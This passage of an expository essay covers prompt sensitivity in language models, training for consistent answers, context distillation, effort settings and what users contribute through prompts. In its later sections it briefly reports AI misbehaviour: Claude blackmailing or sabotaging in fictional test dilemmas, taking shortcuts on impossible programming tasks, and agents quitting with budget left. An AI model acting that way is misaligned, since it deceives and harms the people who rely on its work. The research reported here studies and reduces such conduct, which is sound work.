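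Sadrieh's thesis adds to the doubt, because shuffled batches had the highest average score on three of the four models, and one template per batch did so only on Llama3.2-1B. For Qwen3-8B, shuffled training on templates with the same answers averaged 0.663 in the paper and 0.599 in the thesis. That difference is larger than any between the multi-template methods on this model in the paper. Sadrieh suspects that the thesis results for Qwen3-8B suffered because the model's output layer was not trained. Such set-up details may well matter more than how the batches are filled.

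### Variation on single questions

A model can have the same average score with two templates and still be unreliable. Suppose template A leads to the right answer only on the first of two questions, and template B only on the second. Both score 50 percent, so prompt spread is zero, but whether the model gets each question right depends on the wording. Meincke and colleagues found the same pattern with "please" and "I order you".

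Sadrieh measures how much of the variation an average hides. For each question, take the gap between its best and worst template, and average these gaps over all questions to get the local span. The global span is the prompt spread on the whole dataset. The hidden share is

ρ = 1 − global span / local span.

In the two-question example, the local span is 1, the global span is 0, and ρ is 100 percent. Across the 11 test datasets and four models, ρ averaged 54 percent. On average, then, more than half of the variation came from particular combinations of question and template, and choosing a single "best template" could not remove it. HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, was the exception at about 15 percent, because a few of its templates did badly on nearly every question.

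To reduce this variation, Sadrieh changed how training combines the gradients from different templates. One method, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each template and sets the smallest 20 percent of its entries to zero. For each parameter, it then checks whether the positive or negative entries have the larger total size and averages only the entries with that sign. If three templates would change a parameter by +3, +1 and −2, the method drops the −2 and moves the parameter by +2, whereas an ordinary average would move it by 0.67. Prompt-DARE works in the same way but drops 20 percent of the entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

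Sadrieh measured how much each question's score varied across templates, leaving out questions that the model never got right. With ordinary averaging of the batches, the variance was 0.119 on Llama3.2-1B and 0.111 on Qwen3-0.6B. Prompt-TIES, using the same batches, lowered it to 0.067 and 0.056. If every question behaved alike and answers were either right or wrong, a variance of 0.12 would mean that about one wording in seven gave a different result, and 0.06 about one in sixteen. Average scores fell by less than a point.

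The improvement did not extend to the two larger models. To save computation, Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices instead. A likely reason is that the updates for different templates don't line up parameter by parameter in these matrices, so choosing a direction for each parameter separately makes less sense. But the larger models also had much less variance before the training, so the trial can't separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of size.

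Even on the small models, the result depends on how the answers are scored. When the model only had to rank the given answer options by probability, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by about 11 percent on Llama3.2-1B and 2 percent on Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh reasonably prefers to score written answers because users receive text and not rankings. But it remains unclear whether merging gradients made the model's choice of answers more consistent or mostly the way it wrote them.

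More consistent answers were not always better. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which a Llama3.2-1B model trained with shuffled batches had been especially unstable. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer every time on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

In the thesis, training on more templates also generally helped, though the gains shrank as the number grew. Choosing a good template in advance did not work. On Qwen3-0.6B, training on the template that had performed worst on each dataset gave a slightly higher average score than training on the one that had performed best.

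### When ordinary fine-tuning helps or harms

Many businesses fine-tune a model for one job with one fixed instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how this affects a model's responses to wordings it has not seen. The models had to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi tested each model with ten paraphrased instructions before and after fine-tuning, and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

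| Model | Before | After training on a short instruction | After training on a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a single instruction reduced sensitivity to wording by 54 to 71 percent. At 8 billion, neither the short training instruction nor the more detailed one produced a change clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two was statistically reliable. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave nearly the same difference. For Gemma-2-9B, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically reliable, and Mistral-7B showed no such pattern.

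The detailed instruction told the model to reject passages that merely touch on the topic. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on it slightly lowered the model's score with the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?", from 0.702 to 0.690, but raised its score with a longer, more explicit instruction from 0.719 to 0.745. Fine-tuning on the short instruction improved both scores. This is only one pair of instructions, but it suggests that developers who fine-tune on elaborate prompts should check that the model still handles plain requests as well as before.

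Choi also found that the conclusion can depend on the scoring method. On a second task, judging products in an online shop, Qwen3-8B appeared more sensitive to wording after fine-tuning when Choi scored the answers it wrote. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, there was no increase. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, because the model wrote a valid answer more than 99 percent of the time.

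Choi started from models that developers had already trained as assistants. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, studied the earlier step that turns a base model into one. The usual loss counts only the tokens of the response. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the prompt's tokens a weight λ_p and the response's tokens a weight λ_r, so that training lowers

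−[λ_p Σ log p(prompt token) + λ_r Σ log p(response token)] / N,

where each probability depends on the preceding text and N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning has λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. They trained five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights, 525 runs in all, then measured how much misspellings, rewordings and changes of format affected the probabilities of the models' responses.

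The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. With 35 combinations to choose from, any given one would come out lowest by chance in fewer than one of the 15 on average, so this is not strong evidence against the usual loss. More worryingly, the usual loss often made a model more sensitive than its base version, including Llama-3-8B on all three datasets. Lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity.

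A moderate response weight seemed to balance stability and quality best. The best weights for each model and dataset raised average test scores by 6.55 percent over the usual loss, but Chatterjee and colleagues picked those weights after seeing the scores, which inflates the gain.

The two trials don't really contradict each other. Choi measured how much scores varied on one familiar task, while Chatterjee and colleagues measured shifts in probability across thousands of varied requests. Fine-tuning can make a model reliable on one task and still leave it sensitive to wording in general. A base model may also look stable because it answers every version of a request equally badly.

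### Do the results apply to the largest models?

None of these models had more than 9 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. The general lesson about varied wording probably carries over, since it depends only on models learning from their training data. The rankings of particular methods are much less certain, because they changed between the small and large models in these trials and between Sadrieh's two sets of runs.

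Larger models also tend to be less sensitive to wording before fine-tuning. In Choi's trial, Qwen3-8B was initially about one-seventh as sensitive as Qwen3-1.7B. Developers of frontier models have presumably already trained them on a huge variety of instructions, so adding a handful of templates may achieve little. Even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed some easy questions on repeated runs, however, so some unreliability remains.

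The tests are also limited by their short answers. Most questions had one correct answer from a small set, such as "yes" or "no", so it is easy to say that two responses should match. But two good summaries of the same report may share almost no sentences. A penalty like PPCL's compares predictions token by token, so on long answers it could push the model towards one stock phrasing without making the content more complete. A developer would have to compare the summaries' content, for example by checking whether each mentions the loss.

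Sadrieh also did not test whether the gains remain after the preference training and reinforcement learning that follow instruction fine-tuning in frontier models. Chatterjee and colleagues continued with preference training, and models that had started with better weights still scored higher on general tests afterwards. However, the researchers measured sensitivity to wording only before preference training.

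### Adapting the recipe to stakes cues

All of this work varied templates, paraphrases, spelling or format. None of it trained a model to give the same answer with and without a sentence about someone's job, so applying it to stakes-sensitivity is an extrapolation. The training method also needs some changes, because a sentence about consequences should sometimes change the answer, whereas a paraphrase almost never should.

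A developer could build the training data from pairs of prompts like these:

| What differs between the prompts | Target answers | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "This is very important to my career," added to a request for a summary | The same good summary for both | On the content |
| "I am writing this on a Tuesday," added to the same request | The same good summary for both | On the content |
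| "Nobody will check this before the injection," added to a dose conversion | The same number, with more care in the second | On the number only |
| "The dose is for an infant," added to a question about painkillers | Different answers | None |

The sentence about Tuesday is a control. If it changes a model's answer as much as the sentence about a career does, the model is reacting to added text in general, and training on stakes cues alone would leave most of the problem unfixed.

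The last two rows keep the model from learning to ignore every mention of consequences. For CoIN, the career version would be a positive example and the infant version a particularly useful negative one, because it closely resembles the original question but needs a different answer.

PPCL's penalty also pulls the two predictions towards each other. If the career sentence produces the better summary, the penalty may make that summary worse while improving the one from the plain prompt. The developer should therefore choose a good target answer in advance and train both prompts towards it. The extra terms rarely helped in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, so it makes sense to start with the targets alone and add a penalty only if a gap remains.

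The cues should vary in wording, tone and position. Li and colleagues put all eleven of their emotional sentences at the end of the prompt. A model trained on examples like that might learn to ignore whatever comes last, even an instruction such as "keep it under 200 words". Some training prompts should therefore end with an instruction that matters, and some cues should come at the beginning or in the middle.

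PPCL looked successful until it was tested on different tasks, so the acceptance test for a model trained this way needs new tasks as well as new cues. The tester should also compare answers question by question, because opposite changes cancel out in an average.

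## Making a useful trick the default

A developer who trains a model on many wordings treats the effect of a phrase as a nuisance. But some phrases improve the work, as the effort exhortation did in over three quarters of the writing contests that Zhou and Ackerman's judges decided. The developer then wants to keep the improvement without people having to type the phrase. The training succeeds if a plain request gets answers as good as the phrase used to produce, and adding the phrase no longer helps.

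### "Let's think step by step"

Developers have already made the best-known prompt trick a default. In 2022, researchers found that models solved far more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". The phrase makes a model write out its working before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This helps because a model writes one token at a time and can use everything it has already written. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the results. If it has to answer at once, it must do nearly the whole calculation in a single pass through its layers.

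In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic.

Models soon began to write out their working without being told to "think step by step". *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) found that models from December 2023 usually answered a reasoning question with just "True" or "False", and did better with special instructions or examples. Models from August 2024 gave much longer answers to the plain question, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, no longer gained from the extra instructions. Outsiders can't tell whether developers trained the models to do this or instructed them to in a hidden system prompt. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem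 at length before answering. By 2025, the Wharton researchers who had tested threats and tips reported that "think step by step" was becoming less useful.

How much value step-by-step prompting has lost depends on the comparison. Researchers usually compare step-by-step answers with answers to a prompt that asks for only the final answer, but many models write out their working anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) therefore added a stricter condition, in which they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens, leaving no room for reasoning.

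Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, answered 398 competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode switched off. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over forcing it to answer without working. Under the answer-only prompt, the model wrote more than 16 tokens on 79 percent of the questions, although it had been told not to show any working. So reasoning still raised the model's accuracy by about 16 points, but a user who added the step-by-step phrase would have gained very little. When the prompt didn't mention working, 29 open models answered almost every grade-school mathematics question at length.

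Users can also switch such a default off by accident. On the same grade-school questions, Ariel and colleagues added five examples, with answers but no working, to the start of prompts that asked only for the answer. The share of long answers fell from 43.7 to 4.0 percent, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points. The examples raised the accuracy of forced answers by 2.87 points, so the overall drop came from the models no longer reasoning. A business that adds a few examples without working to its prompt could lose a good default this way without noticing.

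The old phrase may even be counterproductive. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that explicit step-by-step instructions can conflict with how a specialised reasoning model already works through a problem.

### Training the prompt into the weights

The most direct way to absorb a phrase is context distillation, which trains a model to act without a prompt as it already acts with it. It takes four steps:

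1. Collect a large number of plain requests.
2. Add the phrase to each request and record what the model does. In this role, the model is the teacher.
3. Give a copy of the model, the student, the same requests without the phrase.
4. Adjust the student's parameters until its predictions match the teacher's.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method with the objective

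L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ) = Σ p₀(X | C) log [ p₀(X | C) / p_θ(X) ].

C is the fixed prompt, X is the text that follows, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose 90 percent of the original model's summaries mention the loss with the phrase, and 60 percent without it. If we count only whether a summary mentions the loss, the student starts at 60 percent, with a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The divergence falls to about 0.04 when 80 percent of the student's summaries mention the loss, and to zero at 90 percent.

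Training the model on the text of the prompt wouldn't make it behave as if it had been given the prompt. If a prompt consists of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will confidently predict 64 next. A model trained on that list would learn that such lists are common, but it wouldn't predict 64 at the start of the next text it sees. A model trained on documents containing "try as hard as you can" would learn to write that sentence, but wouldn't necessarily try any harder.

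The 2021 experiment distilled a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. In larger models, the distilled version reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. But people who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something.

One possible reason for such losses is that the student learns from text it didn't write. In use, it has to continue its own answer, and after an early slip it may be in a position that its training never covered. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answers during training, and used the teacher only to assess them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation. The student receives the plain request x and writes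 an answer y. At each position t, training lowers

Σ π_θ(v | x, y₍<t₎) [ log π_θ(v | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_T(v | c, x, y₍<t₎) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v, y₍<t₎ is the answer so far, π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher, which also sees the guiding text c. To save computation, the sum can be limited to the tokens that the student considers most likely. The two models have swapped places compared with the 2021 objective, so each token now counts in proportion to how likely the student is to write it. The largest penalties go to things that the student often writes and the prompted teacher would not.

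Ye and colleagues used this method for system prompts and for lessons that models drew from their own earlier solutions. It gave higher accuracy than the methods they compared it with and did less damage to abilities outside the training tasks. The teacher can also be a larger model than the student.

The developer has to decide whether the student should learn the teacher's reasoning or only its final answer. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher reasons on a scratch pad, the software extracts the final answer, and the student learns to give that answer directly. If this works, the user gets the benefit of the reasoning without paying for the extra tokens. But a hard problem may require written steps, in which case the student should learn to write them.

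A different way of writing a prompt into a model's weights has met both halves of the definition of success. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports these results on grade-school word problems:

| Prompt | Original model (%) | Updated model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 40.8 | 59.1 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 59.0 | 58.4 |

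After the update, the model did as well on the plain question as it had with the phrase before, and adding the phrase brought no further improvement. The original model still did better when given sixteen worked solutions, reaching 67.4 percent, so training a model to match one trick doesn't bring out everything it can do.

The second half of the definition doesn't always hold. Bhargava and Witkowski (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, trained step-by-step prompts into a model, often within minutes, and improved its results in six tests on questions asked without the prompt. But when they added a prompt they had already trained in, its effect grew stronger. People who knew the prompt would keep an advantage with such a model. A developer can check for this by running the finished model with and without the prompt.

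Distillation also copies a phrase's side effects. Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation lengthened incident reports, and the positive wording that Patel and Liang tested increased sycophancy. A student model would learn the padding and flattery along with the better work, unless the developer first discarded the teacher's answers that contained them. The career sentence is a poor choice for the same reason. A model that acts as though every user might lose a job could add needless caveats to a recipe. It would be safer to distil a plain instruction to check the work and leave nothing important out.

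### Rewarding the better work

With reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't need a phrase at all. The model answers the same plain request many times, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one common method, GRPO, an answer with reward r counts for

A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average reward for that group of answers and s is their standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and each earns one point, the correct ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If answers with written-out working are correct more often, training makes working more common, even though nobody asked for it.

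Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* explains why making a trick the default can be quick. Rewarding a model on a few thousand mathematics problems can achieve more than the millions of worked examples that developers tried earlier. On this view, training mostly strengthens behaviour that the base model already has. A prompt trick that works is then useful evidence for the developer that the better behaviour is there to strengthen. However, the article notes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

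The difficulty with training on rewards is scoring the answers. A program can check a sum, but a summary needs a judge, and Zhou and Ackerman's judges tended to favour longer texts and rare words. A model trained on such judges' scores would produce more of both. Distillation avoids having to score every answer, but unlike training with rewards, it can't take the student beyond what the prompted teacher does.

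### Changing the product instead

A developer who doesn't want to retrain the model can put the useful instruction in the system prompt, have software rewrite each request, or let the user choose how much work the model does.

| Route | Who benefits | What each request costs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Everyone who uses the model | Only the tokens of any longer answers | The model copies the phrase's side effects |
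| Reinforcement learning | Everyone who uses the model | Only the tokens of any longer answers | The model learns to please a flawed judge |
| System prompt | Users of that product | The instruction's own tokens, plus any longer answers | The instruction has unexpected effects on other tasks |
| Automatic rewriting | Users of that product | Usually another call to a model | The rewritten request is not what the user meant |
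| Effort setting | People who know about it and can change it | More tokens and a longer wait at high effort | The default is wrong for the task |

A single sentence in the system prompt takes up almost no space or computation, but a prompt as long as the fourteen conversations used in 2021 takes up much more on every request, which was one reason for distilling that prompt. Even a short instruction can do harm. In spring 2026, Anthropic added a limit on response length to Claude Code's system prompt, and LeadDev lists this among the changes that made the tool worse at coding.

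Rewriting the user's prompt works well when the best wording depends on the request, as with DALL-E's turtle. If a phrase helps with every task, putting it in the system prompt achieves the same result with less computation. Rewriting also means that people may not see what the software has changed.

### How much effort should be the default?

When users tell a model that a task is important or urge it to do well, they are often trying to make it work harder. Developers can now control that effort directly, but more effort uses more tokens and takes longer, and for many requests it doesn't improve the answer.

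On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic later acknowledged the change was a mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to this change and two others that overlapped with it, so nobody can say how many were about effort. To users, the model seemed to have got worse, even though its weights had not changed.

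Users of Claude Code could raise the setting again themselves, but according to Fortune (2026), subscribers to the Pro version of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default at the time. In response to the complaints, Anthropic planned to test high effort as the default for business customers, even though it uses more tokens and takes longer.

This example uses assumed figures to show why the choice matters. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, 700 trivial and 300 hard. Low effort uses 500 tokens and takes 10 seconds per request, while high effort uses 5,000 tokens and takes 100 seconds. A million tokens cost $20. The model gets 98 percent of the trivial requests right at either setting, but on the hard ones it gets 60 percent right at low effort and 80 percent at high effort.

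| Policy | Cost of tokens | Total waiting time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | $10.00 | 2.8 hours | 866 |
| Always high | $100.00 | 27.8 hours | 926 |
| Chosen per request, without mistakes | $37.00 | 10.3 hours | 926 |
| Chosen per request, with mistakes | $37.90 | 10.5 hours | 914 |

In the last row, the software identifies only 80 percent of the hard requests and misclassifies 10 percent of the trivial ones as hard. Always using high effort would get 12 more answers right, but each of those would cost about $5 and add almost an hour and a half of waiting. That would be well worth it for a hospital, but not for someone who wants a list of cat names.

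High effort is worthwhile when

g × V > C,

where g is the increase in the chance of a correct answer, V is what a correct answer is worth, and C is the cost of the extra tokens and waiting. For a hard request in the example, g is 0.2 and the extra tokens cost 9 cents, so if nobody minds waiting, high effort pays whenever a correct answer is worth more than 45 cents. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the extra 90 seconds cost another 75 cents, and the answer has to be worth more than $4.20. For a trivial request, g is zero, so high effort never pays.

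Models can choose how much effort to use, and Claude Opus 4.6 has done so since February 2026 through a feature called adaptive thinking. The model must estimate g from the request. Ariel and colleagues found some sign of this in models that no one had asked to reason. For every 10 points of difficulty, the odds of a long answer rose by a factor of 1.11. Over the full range of 100 points, that multiplies the odds by about 2.8, so a model that wrote long answers to half of the easiest questions would write them for 74 percent of the hardest. This is better than ignoring difficulty, but it matches length to difficulty only roughly.

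The value of the answer, V, is harder to determine because a model can only learn it from the user. A sentence such as "this is very important to my career" is relevant to V, even though it has no bearing on the correct answer. If the model inferred V from the wording, it would again be sensitive to stakes, and users would again have an incentive to exaggerate them. A cleaner arrangement would have the model judge the difficulty and the user state the value through a visible setting, with a default good enough for people who never change it.

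### Agents that stop too early

A 2026 experiment tested how much of a scoring budget agents leave unused when given a plain prompt. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had to improve the instructions for a smaller model that wrote poems, so that a judge with hidden preferences would rate the poems highly. The agent could learn what the judge liked only by having poems scored, and it had a limited number of scores. Agents with larger budgets used more scores in total but a smaller share of their budget.

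The researchers then told the agents that the task was learnable, that near-perfect results were possible, and that they should keep testing quite different ideas. They also replaced the agent whenever it tried to finish, giving the new agent its predecessor's files and a summary its predecessor had written. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final results at every budget. Telling an agent running on GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable was enough to raise its score from 0.133 to 0.412.

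Demanding more effort worked much less well. In one version, the software refused every submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually wrote that it had run out of useful ideas or reached a plateau, with over half of the budget left on average. When agents had to use 95 percent of the budget before finishing, they wasted scores on large batches of new poems written from instructions they had already tested. A long system prompt urging the agent to try hard didn't help either, although the exhortation had worked for short essays, where the model could work out for itself how to improve.

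A developer can't make the most effective sentence a default, because it told the model that a near-perfect solution existed, which the researchers knew was true of this task. The same sentence would be false for some other tasks, and persistence can lead to shortcuts when no honest solution exists, as Claude showed on impossible programming tasks. A developer could build a product that replaces a stale conversation with a fresh one, since that involves no such claim. But at a budget of 1,000 scores, methods that regularly cleared the agent's context used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the improved prompt alone. The experiment also covered only poems and five hidden judges, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work.

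### Whether a trained default holds elsewhere

A system prompt applies to every request in a product, but a trained habit may appear only in situations that resemble the training. The best evidence comes from attempts to improve models' conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing or sabotaging others in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test in which the assistant always behaved well. Misconduct in the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

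Next, they added a passage to the system prompt while Claude wrote the training answers. In the best version, they asked Claude to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and act openly. They removed the passage before training on the answers, much as in context distillation. Misconduct fell to about 3 percent. Claude had declined to misbehave in both sets of answers, but it explained its reasons more often in the second.

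Even so, training on these test-like cases did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in an audit.

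The advice data differed in more than its use of reasons, so the results don't establish that reasons generalise and examples don't. Claude had rewritten each answer while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's statement of its values. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, so the quality of the answers mattered a lot. The comparison between 15 and 3 percent, which used the same kind of dilemma and the same good behaviour, still favours training on explained decisions.

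Other work suggests that models can learn different lessons from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents used in the earlier training. A model trained on an example of careful work might similarly learn to check figures because readers rely on them, or it might learn that quarterly reports call for checking.

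Training with rewards can also produce broad habits. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, the traits carried over to subjects not covered in training and to other tests of alignment. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. The researchers suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

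Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

All of this concerns ethics, and thoroughness may spread more easily, or less. But a developer who wants a model to work carefully by default would be unwise to train it only on summaries and assume it will be as careful with spreadsheets. The training should cover many kinds of task and explain why a check was worth making. The developer can then use the old trick to test the result. If adding "check your work and leave nothing important out" still improves the answers on tasks that were not in the training, the model isn't yet working as carefully as it could by default on those tasks.

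## What is left to users, and what it costs them

However good a model's defaults become, it can only work from what the user tells it. In *From bench to bot*, a column about AI and scientific writing, Requarth starts with the request "Write me a job description for a tech in a neurophysiology lab" and gets a reasonable but generic answer. Requarth's better prompt includes a sample advertisement to follow and lists the duties and preferred qualifications. Another user might try to improve the same request by searching for better wording, and people call both approaches prompt engineering.

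| Version of the request | What the user changes | What an ideal model would write |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | A good advertisement for a typical lab |
| With task information | Adds mouse colonies, surgery, confocal imaging and the preferred degrees | A good advertisement for this lab |
| With a search for wording | Adds "You are a world-class recruiter", or puts "draft" in place of "write" | The same advertisement as for the original |

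Even the best recruiter would have to ask about the mice before writing the lab's advertisement, but hearing the words "world-class" would not help them write a better one. Training can therefore save users from searching for the right wording, but they would still have to describe the lab, although a well-trained model might ask them to.

It is also hard for users to say what they want. On a Microsoft Research podcast, the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri gave four reasons why prompting is difficult. People don't always know what they want, they may express it less clearly than they think, the model may misunderstand a clear request, and a picture or an essay involves far more choices than a keyword search. Better training mainly helps with misunderstandings. In Suri's example, a user asks for a picture of the singer Bruno Mars on the planet Mars, and realises only after seeing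 it that it should have a moon in the background. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes a similar problem, requirements so obvious to users that they would never write them down but would recognise on sight. People often discover such requirements by correcting a draft, so some of the back-and-forth would remain even with a perfect model.

### The case for leaving room to users

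No single default can suit all users. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than earlier models when the answer could change the result, and supplies a prompt for customers who would rather the model make reasonable assumptions and carry on. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers two opposite passages for the system prompt. One makes Claude change code by default, and the other makes it wait until someone clearly asks for a change. A programmer building a prototype alone may want the first, while a team that maintains a bank's payment system probably wants the second.

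A prompt also takes effect immediately, without waiting for a new model. Anthropic asks businesses whose apps might receive questions about medicine doses to paste a passage into their system prompts. With this passage, Claude takes a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine from the product's label instead of from memory, or refers the parent to a pharmacist or doctor. But parents get this protection only if their app's developer has read Anthropic's page, and the wording differs between models. These limits are a strong argument for eventually training the behaviour in.

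*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much users contribute when a model improves. In December 2023, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it, using at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished received $4, and the best fifth received another $8. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and averaged the cosine similarity between numerical representations of those images and the target.

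People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24 percent longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both groups' prompts, so the extra words were probably description and not padding.

The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts.

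| Prompts written for | Model that drew the images | Gain over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not clearly different from zero) |

About half of the improvement came from the new model and the rest from people's new prompts. This split is rough because, given the p-value of 0.024, the prompts could plausibly have contributed anywhere from 0.001 to 0.015.

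The last row of the table is encouraging for users. The fuller descriptions did no detectable harm on the older model, so someone who had always written them would have been ready for the upgrade. Sclar and colleagues' trial showed that a layout tuned to one model may not work as well on another.

Automatic rewriting cut the advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58 percent, to 0.0069. Kilpatrick had praised the same kind of expansion for adding lily pads to a picture of a turtle. Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the participant's meaning. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers couldn't completely switch off the rewriting in the comparison group.

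The task was particularly hard for a rewriter, though, because participants wanted to match one specific image and GPT-4 had only their words to go on. Someone who just wants a nice picture of a turtle may like the lily pads. The task was also unusually favourable to users, who could compare every attempt with the target and could win money. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report has no ideal summary to compare the result with, and may not notice that it leaves out the loss.

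### The case against making users search

Most of the costs come from searching for wording. As calculated earlier, telling a 52 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes about 9,800 answers for each wording. If each answer uses 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $20, comparing two wordings costs about $196. The search pays for itself when

N × g × V > S,

where N is the number of times someone will use the prompt before the task or model changes, S is the cost of the search, and g and V are again the increase in the chance of a correct answer and its value. If a correct answer is worth $5, a two-point gain is worth 10 cents per request, and the test pays for itself after 1,960 requests. A business with thousands of requests a day would recover the money within a day. Someone who summarises one report a week would need almost 38 years, even if the first phrase they tried worked and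 they had a reliable way to score the answers.

Automatic prompt search reduces the work of finding a good prompt. A program proposes wordings, tests each one on a set of examples, and refines the most successful. But it needs many examples with known scores, as Wenliang and colleagues' work with film reviews showed, or the best result may be due to chance. The method therefore suits a business that does the same task many times, but does little for a person with one report.

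General rules for good wording would spare users the search for prompt tricks. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in 132,000 prompts: 12,000 instructions and ten variants of each. The variants were paraphrases or had a different tone, spelling errors, irrelevant background or vaguer wording. Qwen-plus answered all the prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also varied less in score between variants. This variation statistically accounted for 70 percent of the differences in average score, a relationship the researchers call a scaling law.

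Much of it could come from arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 20, the failure lowers the average to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 20. The grading instructions probably exaggerated the variation too, because they required different scores for even slightly different answers.

The best and steadiest instructions more often contained technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". The kind of task could explain this, since an instruction that mentions an algorithm is probably about programming. Xie and colleagues therefore built a program that adds such terms and directions to ordinary prompts, and tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task.

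| Task | Average score, before and after | Standard deviation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Converting formats | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

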